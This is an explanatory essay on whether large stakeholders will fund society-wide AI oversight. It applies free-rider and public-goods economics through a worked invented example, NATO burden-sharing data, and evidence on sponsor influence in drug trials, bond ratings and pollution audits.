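# Will large stakeholders pay for society-wide oversight of AI?

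## Oversight of AI as a good that everyone uses and few pay for

Society-wide oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out what AI systems and the companies that make them are doing, and acting on the findings. Governments do part of this work, AI companies do part of it on themselves, and a small number of outside organisations do the rest. It costs money to hire testers, rent computers and keep records. The people who benefit greatly outnumber the people who pay. For example, a warning that a model gives dangerous medical advice is worth as much to a hospital that did not pay for the test as to whoever commissioned it. Economists have studied such goods since the 1950s and have a standard explanation of why they are undersupplied and when one large beneficiary will supply them anyway.

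### Public goods and free riders

A public good, as the economist Paul Samuelson described it in 1954, is one that many people can use at once without using it up, and from which it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. The usual examples, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, are radio broadcasts, national defence and clean air. A dinner is not a public good, because once one person has eaten it, nobody else can. Whether a supplier can exclude people depends more on technology than on logic. Anyone with an aerial can receive broadcast television, but a cable company can cut off households that do not pay.

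Free-riding means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. It need not involve dishonesty. If the good is scarce, one person's payment will not make up the shortage, and if it is plentiful, that person can have it for free. Someone who thinks only of their own interest therefore keeps the money in both cases, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody provides the good. The philosopher David Hume gave the example of draining a meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

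### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity means the people, tests, access, data and institutions that let a society find out what AI systems and their makers are doing and act on it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) sets out a distinction some writers make between oversight, meaning watching what others do, and control, meaning the power to start, restrict or stop an action. The definition here includes both, because watching is of little use to a society that can't intervene. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, names four components of effective oversight of AI agents: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and intervention in time. The fieldwork covered one laboratory rather than a country, but a regulator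 would seem to need all four components too.

The most familiar part of this capacity is model testing, in which evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. Incident reporting collects accounts of failures so that companies can learn from each other's accidents. Audits go further than either of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as rigorous third-party checks on a developer's safety and security claims, and on its systems and practices, by people with deep and secure access to non-public information. Such access can cover a model's internals, how the company trained it, governance records and interviews with staff.

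At present, third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, largely depend on the developer for access and permission, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluation. Oversight also requires people who can interpret the results, and according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), too few people understand what a model does and can explain it in terms that democratic institutions can use. Finally, oversight requires independent measurement of AI's effects on society, for instance on work or politics.

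Brundage and colleagues judge that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside assessments rely on public information. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) supports their view. It found that the leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

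### Which parts a society can share

A published test result is among the purest public goods in AI oversight. Any number of people can read it, and once it is out, nobody can withhold it from those who did not pay. A company's monitoring of its own systems, by contrast, is a private purchase. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them, and free-riding is a small problem because the company keeps most of the benefit.

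Audits are part open and part closed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted version, and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that let people compare models, are also partly open. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a good benchmark as a public good but argue that its live questions must stay secret, because developers who can see them can train their models to answer them. The scores, the methods, the evaluators' credentials and the checks for leaks can all be open.

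Esposito and Zhang also model why private producers spend too little on benchmarks. A producer captures only a fraction of the value that a valid benchmark creates, and the rest goes to regulators, buyers, researchers and the public. If that fraction were a fifth, the producer would stop spending when one more dollar created five dollars of value, because only one of the five would go to the producer. Esposito and Zhang assume the fraction and do not measure it.

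The shortfall also comes back every year, because benchmarks have to be replaced as models improve. Once models learn to answer the easy questions, those questions no longer separate a strong model from a weaker one. AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release. Replacements need harder questions, which require scarcer experts. Esposito and Zhang used data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, to compare what people earned there with what they earned in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest. These figures come from one vendor and measure the cost of expertise rather than the value of a test, but they fit the idea that testing costs more as AI improves.

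### Why private control does not add up to collective control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society even if every company, ministry and household controlled its own AI. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience, for example, has to take some notice of both groups. AI that replaces workers, officials and soldiers removes that dependence, and with it much of the influence people have through votes and purchases. This can happen even if every AI obeys its owner. A firm that hands decisions to AI gains on its rivals, the rivals follow, and people end up with less say over the economy. In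 a follow-up post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit considers a world where everyone has a loyal personal AI, and expects states and corporations to have stronger ones that coordinate better. One commenter replied that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate well too. Another proposed a parliament of equally powerful AI representatives managed by government, which would still rely on a public institution. The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it may be wrong about how much influence people will lose. Even if it is, someone who watches only their own AI cannot see the combined effect of everyone's.

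Society-wide oversight requires measuring AI's overall influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the proportion of widely read or watched material that people still create, and the complexity of legislation. They add that many of these social systems have no outside reference point for judging the measurements. Few firms need such figures for their own business, and anyone could use them once they were published, so private buyers are probably less likely to pay for this measurement than for any other part of oversight capacity.

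### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Some shared projects succeed despite free-riding. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which divides groups into three kinds.

In a privileged group, at least one member gains more from the shared good than the good costs in total. That member will pay for all of it if necessary, and the others use it free. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice when one doesn't contribute, and they can bargain. Three AI companies would be in this position if each wanted a common testing standard but none would pay for it alone. A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so nobody pays without compulsion or a side benefit that only contributors receive.

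The general public is a latent group for AI oversight, because someone who sends ten dollars to a testing organisation will not change what the testers find and will hear the warnings whether or not they gave. Olson explains in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) that a member who acts for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million gets a millionth. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed all have obvious common interests, but Olson found that no major country had most of its consumers in an organisation that worked mainly for them. Doctors and lawyers do organise, but their associations can offer members certification, referrals and insurance. It is not clear what an AI oversight fund could offer an ordinary person that everyone else would not also get.

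The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people contribute to large causes more often than pure self-interest would predict, so the tendency of large groups not to fund shared goods has exceptions, and small donors may pay for some oversight. The public can also pay through taxes. A vote on whether everyone must contribute removes the option of leaving it to others, and large populations ordinarily get defence or clean air this way. The amount of oversight would then depend on what governments decide to buy.

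According to Wikisum's *Hardin collective action*, the political theorist Russell Hardin objected that Olson had conflated a group's size with whether any one member gains enough to act alone. The two are often related, but a large group can also have such a member. The group that benefits from AI oversight contains hundreds of millions of people who will never pay for it directly, but also governments, some of the world's largest companies and a few very rich individuals. If one of these gains enough to act alone, the group is privileged despite its size, and everyone else can free-ride on the largest beneficiary. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

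### Three tests for a payer

Whether a particular government, company or donor will fill that role depends on three questions.

1. Does its gain exceed the cost? Only the payer's own gain counts here. Oversight can be worth many times its price to society and still go unfunded if the benefit is spread so widely that no single payer sees enough of it.
2. Does it want the shared good, or only protection for itself? A company can spend heavily on watching its own systems and leave everyone else no better informed. A payer that does want the shared good may still prefer a different version of it from the one other users would choose, a gap that goes by the name of provision bias.
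3. Will it keep paying? Benchmarks wear out, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. One generous year buys little, and users who have had oversight free have had no reason to prepare a replacement.

Five main groups could pay for this oversight. Governments can fund it through taxes, and the British and American governments already run bodies that test advanced models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes give outside evaluators access to non-public information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Industry bodies would spread the cost over their members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier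 AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 without government oversight. Insurers lose money when AI causes harm that their policies cover, so they have a reason to find out how likely that harm is. Wealthy donors can pay for nonprofit evaluators without needing a return, but they can stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

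## When one actor gains enough to pay alone

Olson used algebra to express when a payer's gain exceeds the cost. Later economists built a fuller model that predicts who pays, how much, and what happens when a government also pays. An invented example makes both easier to follow.

In this example, ten organisations use the results of AI oversight. One has a budget of $100 million a year and the other nine have $10 million each. They all have the same preferences, and each would spend a fifth of its budget on oversight and the rest on its own purposes if it were the only one. All ten can use any oversight that one of them buys. An organisation that keeps x for itself when total spending on oversight is G has utility 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln G. The logarithm (ln) means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Few real organisations would spend a fifth of their budget on oversight, but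 the number keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Olson's condition

Suppose a shared good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a share F of the value. That member gains F times V and, if nobody else helps, pays C. Olson concluded that the member can be expected to pay alone if

F > C/V.

If a good is worth five times its cost, a member who receives more than a fifth of the benefit gains by paying for the good alone. If it is worth only slightly more than its cost, a member has to receive nearly all of the benefit to gain by doing so.

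The example compares $20 million of oversight with the $2.4 million that the nine small organisations would supply without the large one (worked out below). An organisation that had spent none of its budget would give up about 41 per cent of it to have the higher level instead of the lower. Across all ten, that comes to $78 million, so C/V is 20/78, or 26 per cent. The large organisation passes easily with 53 per cent of the value, while each small one has about 5 per cent and fails. Five small ones together would just pass, but they would first have to find each other and agree.

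Olson assumed that the payer keeps buying as long as another unit is worth more to it than the unit costs. It therefore stops where F times the group's gain from another unit equals the unit's cost. The group would be better off if the payer continued until the group's entire gain from another unit had fallen to that cost. Because F is less than one, the payer stops too early. Olson compared this to a tenant farmer who pays for all the fertiliser but keeps only part of the crop, and so uses less fertiliser than would be best for the farm as a whole.

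The large organisation stops paying at $20 million, where another $1 million of oversight is worth exactly $1 million to it. The same $1 million is worth $125,000 to each of the nine others, so the total gain is $2.125 million. The large organisation's share of that gain is 47 per cent, down from 53 per cent before it paid anything, because it has spent a fifth of its money and values the remaining dollars more highly. The best level for the group is $38 million, a fifth of all ten budgets combined, so the single payer supplies a little over half of that.

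The nine small organisations pay nothing. Each would have bought $2 million of oversight on its own and now gets ten times that for free. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by it. The large organisation is still better off paying than stopping.

The large actor might threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute. Olson doubted that such threats work, because the large actor would suffer most from carrying them out, and even a successful threat would extract little from members who have little to give.

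Olson also expected the first units of a shared good to be the most expensive, because someone has to set up an organisation and many goods can't be bought in small pieces. A testing body, for example, needs secure computers and trained staff before it runs its first test. A payer might therefore reasonably refuse to fund a small programme but agree to fund a larger one.

Olson's condition creates only a presumption that someone will pay. If several members of a group would each gain from paying alone, each could wait for another to go first. Olson thought it unlikely that all of them would make that mistake permanently.

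### Everyone chooses at once

Olson mostly considered one payer at a time. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models everyone's choices together. Each person divides a budget between private spending and a gift to the shared good, taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. An equilibrium is a set of gifts where nobody wants to change their own after seeing the others.

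In the example, an organisation with budget w gives an amount g that makes its last dollar of oversight as useful to it as its last dollar of private spending. If the others supply G₋, this means 0.2/(g + G₋) = 0.8/(w − g), which rearranges to

g = 0.2w − 0.8G₋, or zero if that is negative.

Each organisation gives a fifth of its budget minus 80 cents for every dollar that others give, or nothing if the result is negative. If no one else gives, the large organisation gives $20 million. A small organisation's result is then $2 million minus $16 million, so it gives nothing. No organisation would gain by changing its contribution, so this is an equilibrium.

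This equilibrium is also the only one. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that, under weak assumptions, their model always has exactly one. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) explains why with diagrams. A person who gets some of the shared good for free is in effect richer, and spends the extra wealth partly on that good and partly on private things. An extra dollar from others therefore reduces that person's gift by less than a dollar. There can be several equilibria if people want less of the shared good as they get richer, but that seems unlikely for AI oversight.

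Because the equilibrium is unique, the small organisations cannot settle into paying while the large one uses their work for free. Suppose each of the nine gave $2 million. The large organisation would respond by giving $5.6 million. Each small organisation would then want to stop paying, because the others would be supplying $21.6 million.

In the model, actors also need a minimum budget before they contribute. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the research that followed the 1986 article, derives this threshold for people with the same tastes. In the example it is four times the amount of oversight supplied, or $80 million. A newcomer with a budget of $79 million would be nearly eight times the size of the small organisations and would still contribute nothing. If real payers behaved this way, the second-largest beneficiary of AI oversight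 might not share the cost.

If the large organisation leaves, each of the remaining nine gives about $270,000, for a total of $2.4 million. Supply falls by 88 per cent, although the large organisation had only 53 per cent of the money. The best total for the nine as a group would be $18 million. Recruiting more small organisations hardly helps, because the others give less when a new one joins, and the total never passes $2.5 million however many join.

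### Moving money between payers

The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income between people who already contribute to a shared good does not change the total amount they supply. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended this result, which economists call neutrality.

Suppose one of the small organisations in the example instead has a budget of $100 million, so that there are two large ones. Each now gives $11.1 million, for a total of $22.2 million. Doubling the number of large payers raises the total by only a tenth, because each relies partly on the other. If $5 million then moves from one large organisation to the other, the poorer one gives $6.1 million and the richer one $16.1 million. The total is still $22.2 million, and each still keeps $88.9 million for its own purposes.

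Ley shows that neutrality holds only while nobody loses more than they were giving. If the transfer is $20 million instead of $5 million, the poorer organisation stops contributing and the richer one, with $120 million, supplies $24 million alone. Concentrating money has increased the supply here, and a merger of large payers would also tend to increase it.

Transferring money from non-contributors to contributors can also increase supply. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which such a transfer leaves everyone better off, including those who lose the money. That would not happen in the original example, because nine small organisations are too few. If each sent $1 to the large one, it would spend $1.80 of the $9 on oversight, which would be worth about 23 cents to each sender. With more than 40 small organisations, the added oversight would be worth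 more than $1 to each sender. But none would send the dollar alone, so the arrangement needs a tax or a binding agreement. This is an argument for collecting small sums from many users of AI and giving them to whichever body already pays for oversight, even if that body keeps most of the money for other things.

### When public money replaces private money

Neutrality makes it hard for governments to add to private spending. Suppose a government taxes the large organisation $5 million and spends the money on oversight. With $95 million left and $5 million of oversight already funded, the organisation gives $15 million, so the total remains $20 million. Economists call this complete crowding out.

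Crowding out is only partial if the tax falls on someone else. If the nine small organisations pay the $5 million, the large one cuts its gift from $20 million to $16 million and the total rises to $21 million, so each public dollar adds 20 cents. *Public Goods*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, derives the general formula for a single contributor, in which the offset grows with the contributor's share of the tax. Once public spending passes $25 million, the large organisation gives nothing, so there is no private money left to crowd out.

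A government could also reach the best level of oversight by taking a fifth of every budget, which would raise $38 million. The large organisation would gain, since it would pay the same $20 million as before and get almost twice as much oversight. But each small organisation would be slightly worse off than when it paid nothing and relied on the oversight funded by the large one. In a vote, the levy would lose nine to one. If the large organisation had left, all nine small ones would gain from a levy of a fifth on themselves, because it would raise $18 million instead of $2.4 million. A group that relies on one payer may therefore have little reason to support a tax until that payer leaves.

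Few economists believe that crowding out is ever this exact. Faias and colleagues quote two who found the model's results "apparently implausible". *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) attributes such results to the assumption that people care about their own gift only because it raises the total, and concludes that the assumption has untenable implications. James Andreoni later added the satisfaction people get from giving itself, which he called a warm glow. Someone who enjoys giving will not cut back dollar for dollar when the government contributes. For a company, good publicity from funding safety tests might have a similar effect.

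### Many payers, few contributors

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, tested the model with large populations. He found that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. In Faias and colleagues' summary of the result, only the richest contribute.

In the example, ten organisations with $100 million each, alongside the nine small ones, would supply $24.4 million in total. A hundred such organisations would supply $24.9 million, and no number would take the total past $25 million. But the best level rises with the number of users. With ten large organisations it is $218 million, so they supply about a ninth of it. The minimum budget for contributing also rises, to nearly $98 million, so only the richest contribute.

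Andreoni intended this prediction as a criticism. Real charities have many donors of ordinary means, and Ley notes that reported donations in the United States amount to about 2 per cent of national output. Andreoni concluded that a realistic model needs motives besides concern for the total. The prediction may be more accurate for AI oversight than for famine relief, because ordinary donors get less of a warm glow from funding a test of whether a model can help with weapons, but this is a guess.

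Large groups can also do better than Olson predicted when they compete for a political decision. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that lobby against one another. It finds that the larger group is more likely to win if extra effort gets harder quickly enough as each member does more. A thousand people can each spare an hour more easily than one person can spare a thousand hours. The model fits a campaign for a law on AI testing better than it fits paying for the tests. It also leaves out the case of a member willing to pay alone.

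### Evidence from NATO

Military alliances were the first large test of the theory. An army that deters an attack on one ally protects the others too. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that larger allies would spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the United States had the largest national output, $569 billion, and spent the largest share of it on defence, 9.0 per cent. Luxembourg had the smallest output, $0.5 billion, and spent the smallest share, 1.7 per cent. The pattern was looser between these extremes. Germany had the second-largest economy and spent 5.5 per cent, while Turkey had the tenth-largest and spent 5.8 per cent. The rank correlation between output and the share spent on defence was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and around 0 means they are unrelated.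 For 1960 it was 0.64. Both were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and differences in income per head did not explain the relationship.

With only 14 countries, removing one can change the correlation a lot. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its campaign against the independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending unrelated to the alliance. Removing Portugal from their table raises the correlation to about 0.73. Removing the United States instead lowers it to about 0.36, so the pattern depends heavily on one very large payer.

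Their more persuasive test compared two kinds of NATO spending. Each country paid the whole cost of its own forces, but the allies split the cost of shared depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. A country that pays a tenth of the cost of each new pipeline gets ten dollars' worth for every dollar it spends, so it has less reason to stop early. For this shared spending, the correlation between national income and the percentage of it that a country paid was −0.54, so smaller allies tended to carry the heavier burden. The theory predicts this contrast between the two kinds of spending, but the depots and pipelines also brought property and foreign currency to the mostly smaller countries in continental Europe that hosted them, which could partly explain the result.

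The same arrangement would work well in the invented example. If the organisations split the cost of every unit in proportion to their budgets, all ten would choose $38 million of oversight. Getting the small ones to join would be difficult, because they do better by staying out as long as the large one pays.

Olson and Zeckhauser found weaker signs of the pattern elsewhere. Across 97 members of the United Nations, richer countries tended to pay a larger share of their assigned contributions, sometimes more than the full amount (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation between national income and the share of income given was 0.77 in 1960 but 0.44 in 1962. The later figure, from 12 countries, was not statistically significant. Scholars of international relations later used similar reasoning to build hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state supplies order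 for everyone.

Later researchers have questioned whether alliances cause the pattern. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, note that most studies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact find heavier burdens in larger economies, but that researchers had rarely checked whether the same is true of countries outside alliances. If large countries spend more on defence whether or not they have allies, the correlation is weak evidence of free-riding. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer went further in 2015 and disputed that an ally's size determines how much it free-rides. The NATO record shows that a very large beneficiary may pay more than its proportionate share for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that the other members' sizes predict their contributions.

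Olson and Zeckhauser argue that, as an exception to the theory, a country that feels extremely insecure may not cut its own spending as its allies spend more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. A serious AI accident could make governments behave the same way for a time.

### The total, the best and the weakest

Everything so far assumes that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some shared goods work differently. If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the dyke around it, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest contribution. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so only the best shot counts.

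AI oversight includes all three kinds of good, and one large payer helps much more with some than with others. The amounts below come from applying Hirshleifer's distinction to the ten organisations. Which kind each activity belongs to is a matter of judgement.

| What sets the level | Parts of AI oversight | Level with the large organisation | Level without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | Number of models tested, collection of incident reports, measurement of AI's effects on society | $20 million | $2.4 million |
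| The best contribution | A new method for detecting a dangerous ability, a well-made benchmark, the discovery of a serious flaw | $20 million | $2 million |
| The weakest contribution | Security among developers with equally dangerous models, testing rules in countries between which companies can move | $2 million at best | $2 million at best |

Once someone has published a good method for detecting a dangerous ability, a worse one adds little. One rich payer can therefore supply such a method to the whole world, and two payers working on it separately may waste money. If the large organisation leaves, one of the nine would still find it worthwhile to spend $2 million, though each would prefer that another did. Few activities work entirely this way. A second laboratory that repeats a test can catch the first one's mistakes, so part of its work is additive.

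When the weakest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone, the large organisation's wealth hardly matters. No small organisation would spend more than $2 million on its own stretch of the dyke, and the large one gains nothing by building higher than its neighbours. It could pay to raise everyone's stretch, but each extra $1 million of height would cost it $10 million. Even if the nine small organisations kept up their own spending, the large one would raise the level only from $2 million to about $2.4 million. A country with excellent testing rules is in a similar position if a developer can release the same model from a country with none. Money from one large payer is then less useful than an agreement on minimum standards, or help for whoever is furthest behind.

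### Where oversight departs from the model

The model assumes that a dollar is equally useful whoever spends it. But AI developers control access to their systems, so the largest potential payer may be unable to run a test at any price, and the developer may have little reason to share its own findings. The model also assumes that everyone can see how much of the good exists. People who can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one may think they already have enough oversight, and so pay for less than they would if they knew the difference.

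Payers also choose independently in the model, whereas a handful of AI companies and governments can negotiate with one another. Negotiation could raise the supply if they agree to split the cost of each additional test, but it could also fail for the reasons Olson gave.

The model also omits private benefits, which probably makes it too pessimistic. A developer that pays for an outside test learns about its own product, and a government that runs a testing institute gains expertise it can use elsewhere. Olson and Zeckhauser found such benefits so important in NATO that they suggested some disagreement among allies helps an alliance, because countries that distrust each other maintain larger armies.

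The most doubtful assumption is that everyone wants the same good. When the large organisation in the example spends $20 million, the other nine receive more of exactly what they would have bought for themselves. This assumption did not hold even for NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser note that its members disagreed about the balance between nuclear and conventional forces, and that some might provide more troops in return for influence over policy.

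Differences over AI oversight are likely to be wider. A defence ministry may want tests of whether a model can help to build weapons, a hospital wants to know whether its medical advice is safe, and a trade union wants figures on lost jobs. Some findings would also harm the organisation best able to pay for them. If a test result might delay a profitable product, the developer could lose more from the test than it gains, and Olson's condition would fail however valuable the result was to everyone else. If there are two kinds of oversight, a large payer could fund the kind it prefers and leave the other to organisations too small to buy much of it.

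## How the payer's interests change what gets overseen

The ten organisations in the invented example all wanted the same oversight. Suppose instead that there are two kinds. The first covers dangers that the large organisation also fears, such as a model that helps criminals build a weapon. The second examines the large organisation itself, including whether its safety claims are true and how its products affect users. If the large organisation is an AI developer, tests for weapons knowledge protect it along with everyone else, while an inquiry into whether it hid an accident will probably cost it money. Similarly, a government may gladly pay to test companies' models but not want to fund a study of its own use of AI for surveillance.

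### Two kinds of oversight in the example

The large organisation still has $100 million and each of the nine small ones has $10 million. The large one now has utility 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln A, with no weight on B. Each small one has utility 0.8 ln x + 0.1 ln A + 0.1 ln B. Every organisation cares about oversight as much as before, and only the split between A and B has changed.

The large organisation spends a fifth of its budget, $20 million, on A. At that level another dollar of A is worth only about 6 cents to a small organisation, so the small ones leave A to the large one and buy B. If each gives b, the total is 9b, and each stops where its last dollar of B is as useful as its last dollar of private spending:

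0.1/(9b) = 0.8/(10 − b).

Each therefore gives about $137,000, and B receives $1.2 million in total. If the nine acted together, each would count the benefit to all of them and give $1.1 million, bringing B to $10 million. Without such an agreement, A receives 16 times as much as B, although nine of the ten organisations want the two equally.

| Arrangement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses separately | $20 million | $1.2 million |
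| The large organisation leaves | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| The nine small ones agree on B | $20 million | $10 million |
| A $10 million tax on the large one pays for B | $18 million | $10 million |

If the large organisation left, most of A would disappear but B would hardly change, because the organisation doesn't fund B. The tax also works differently from before, when the large organisation cut its own spending by the full amount of the tax. Here it has no spending on B to cut, so it can cut only a little of A. The nine stop their own small gifts, but B still rises by $8.8 million while A falls by $2 million. This suggests that public money adds the most oversight when it funds the kinds that large private payers avoid.

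The large organisation might also dislike B. If it disliked B a quarter as strongly as it liked A (a weight of −0.05), it would give up as much as $9.9 million to keep B at $1.2 million instead of $10 million. The nine would spend almost exactly as much to raise B. In practice, a large payer can probably influence B for much less.

### How a payer can influence oversight

There are at least six ways to do this, and none requires anyone to lie.

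1. The payer picks the topic. A developer might commission ten tests of weapons knowledge and none of how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers. Every report could be accurate, and readers would still learn nothing about B.
2. The payer controls access. A developer might give evaluators a few days with a finished model, which may reveal what the model can do but not what the company knew before releasing it.
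3. The payer chooses the judge. It can ask several evaluators how they would do the work and hire the one with the gentlest method. All of them may be honest.
4. The payer controls publication. If it commissions five reports and the contract lets it withhold one, outsiders see four good results and assume that there were four tests.
5. The evaluator hopes for more work. An evaluator with one large client knows that a harsh verdict may be the last one that client pays for, and this is most likely to matter in borderline cases.
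6. The payer's work displaces independent work. If demand from the large organisation doubles what expert testers charge, the nine still spend $1.2 million on B but get half as much testing for it. If they cannot tell A from B, they see $20 million of oversight already in place and may give nothing.

### Drug trials and bond ratings

Researchers in medicine, finance and environmental regulation have measured some of these effects. Medicine has the most evidence, because reports of clinical trials usually state who paid. In 2017, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical-evidence charity Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body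 of Medical Science*.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), although Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low quality. The data on harms were too limited to show a difference in either direction.

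Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Industry-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The standard checks of a study's quality do not detect whatever skews the results. The skew may arise earlier, when the sponsor decides which drug to compare with its own, or later, when it decides what to publish.

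Part of the pattern may have a more innocent explanation, which is that companies pay mainly for trials they already expect to succeed, so accurate trials favour them more often. This does not easily explain another finding, from six of the papers, that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

More recent trials show a similar gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Of the 303 funded by industry alone, 279 (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 (80 per cent) of the 106 that also had other funders. Heavily cited trials are probably more successful than average, so both percentages are likely to be too high for trials in general. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference.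 Of the trials that had done so, 90 per cent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 84 per cent of those that had not, a gap that chance could explain. Only five of the 409 simply made their data available to others.

Bond ratings offer a cleaner comparison because two agencies rated the same bonds but changed their business models at different times. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Economists call this newer arrangement, in which the company being rated chooses and pays the agency, issuer-pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

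Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings had risen. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the borrower $51,000 a year. The bias was modest, and S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

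A rating agency's hope of repeat business may also affect its ratings. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to press the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have partly noticed, since they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

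Investors have interests too, so having them pay for ratings again would not remove the problem. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one about to buy it gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards their investor client's position. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to examine the rating.

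### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which researchers deliberately changed the arrangement. Neither earlier body of evidence comes from such an experiment. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and at the time of the study each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the safeguards were that auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

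The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Under the old system plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements.
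- Independent engineers returned unannounced to a random fifth of the readings and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year they paid the auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks more than the others.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked some plants still under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

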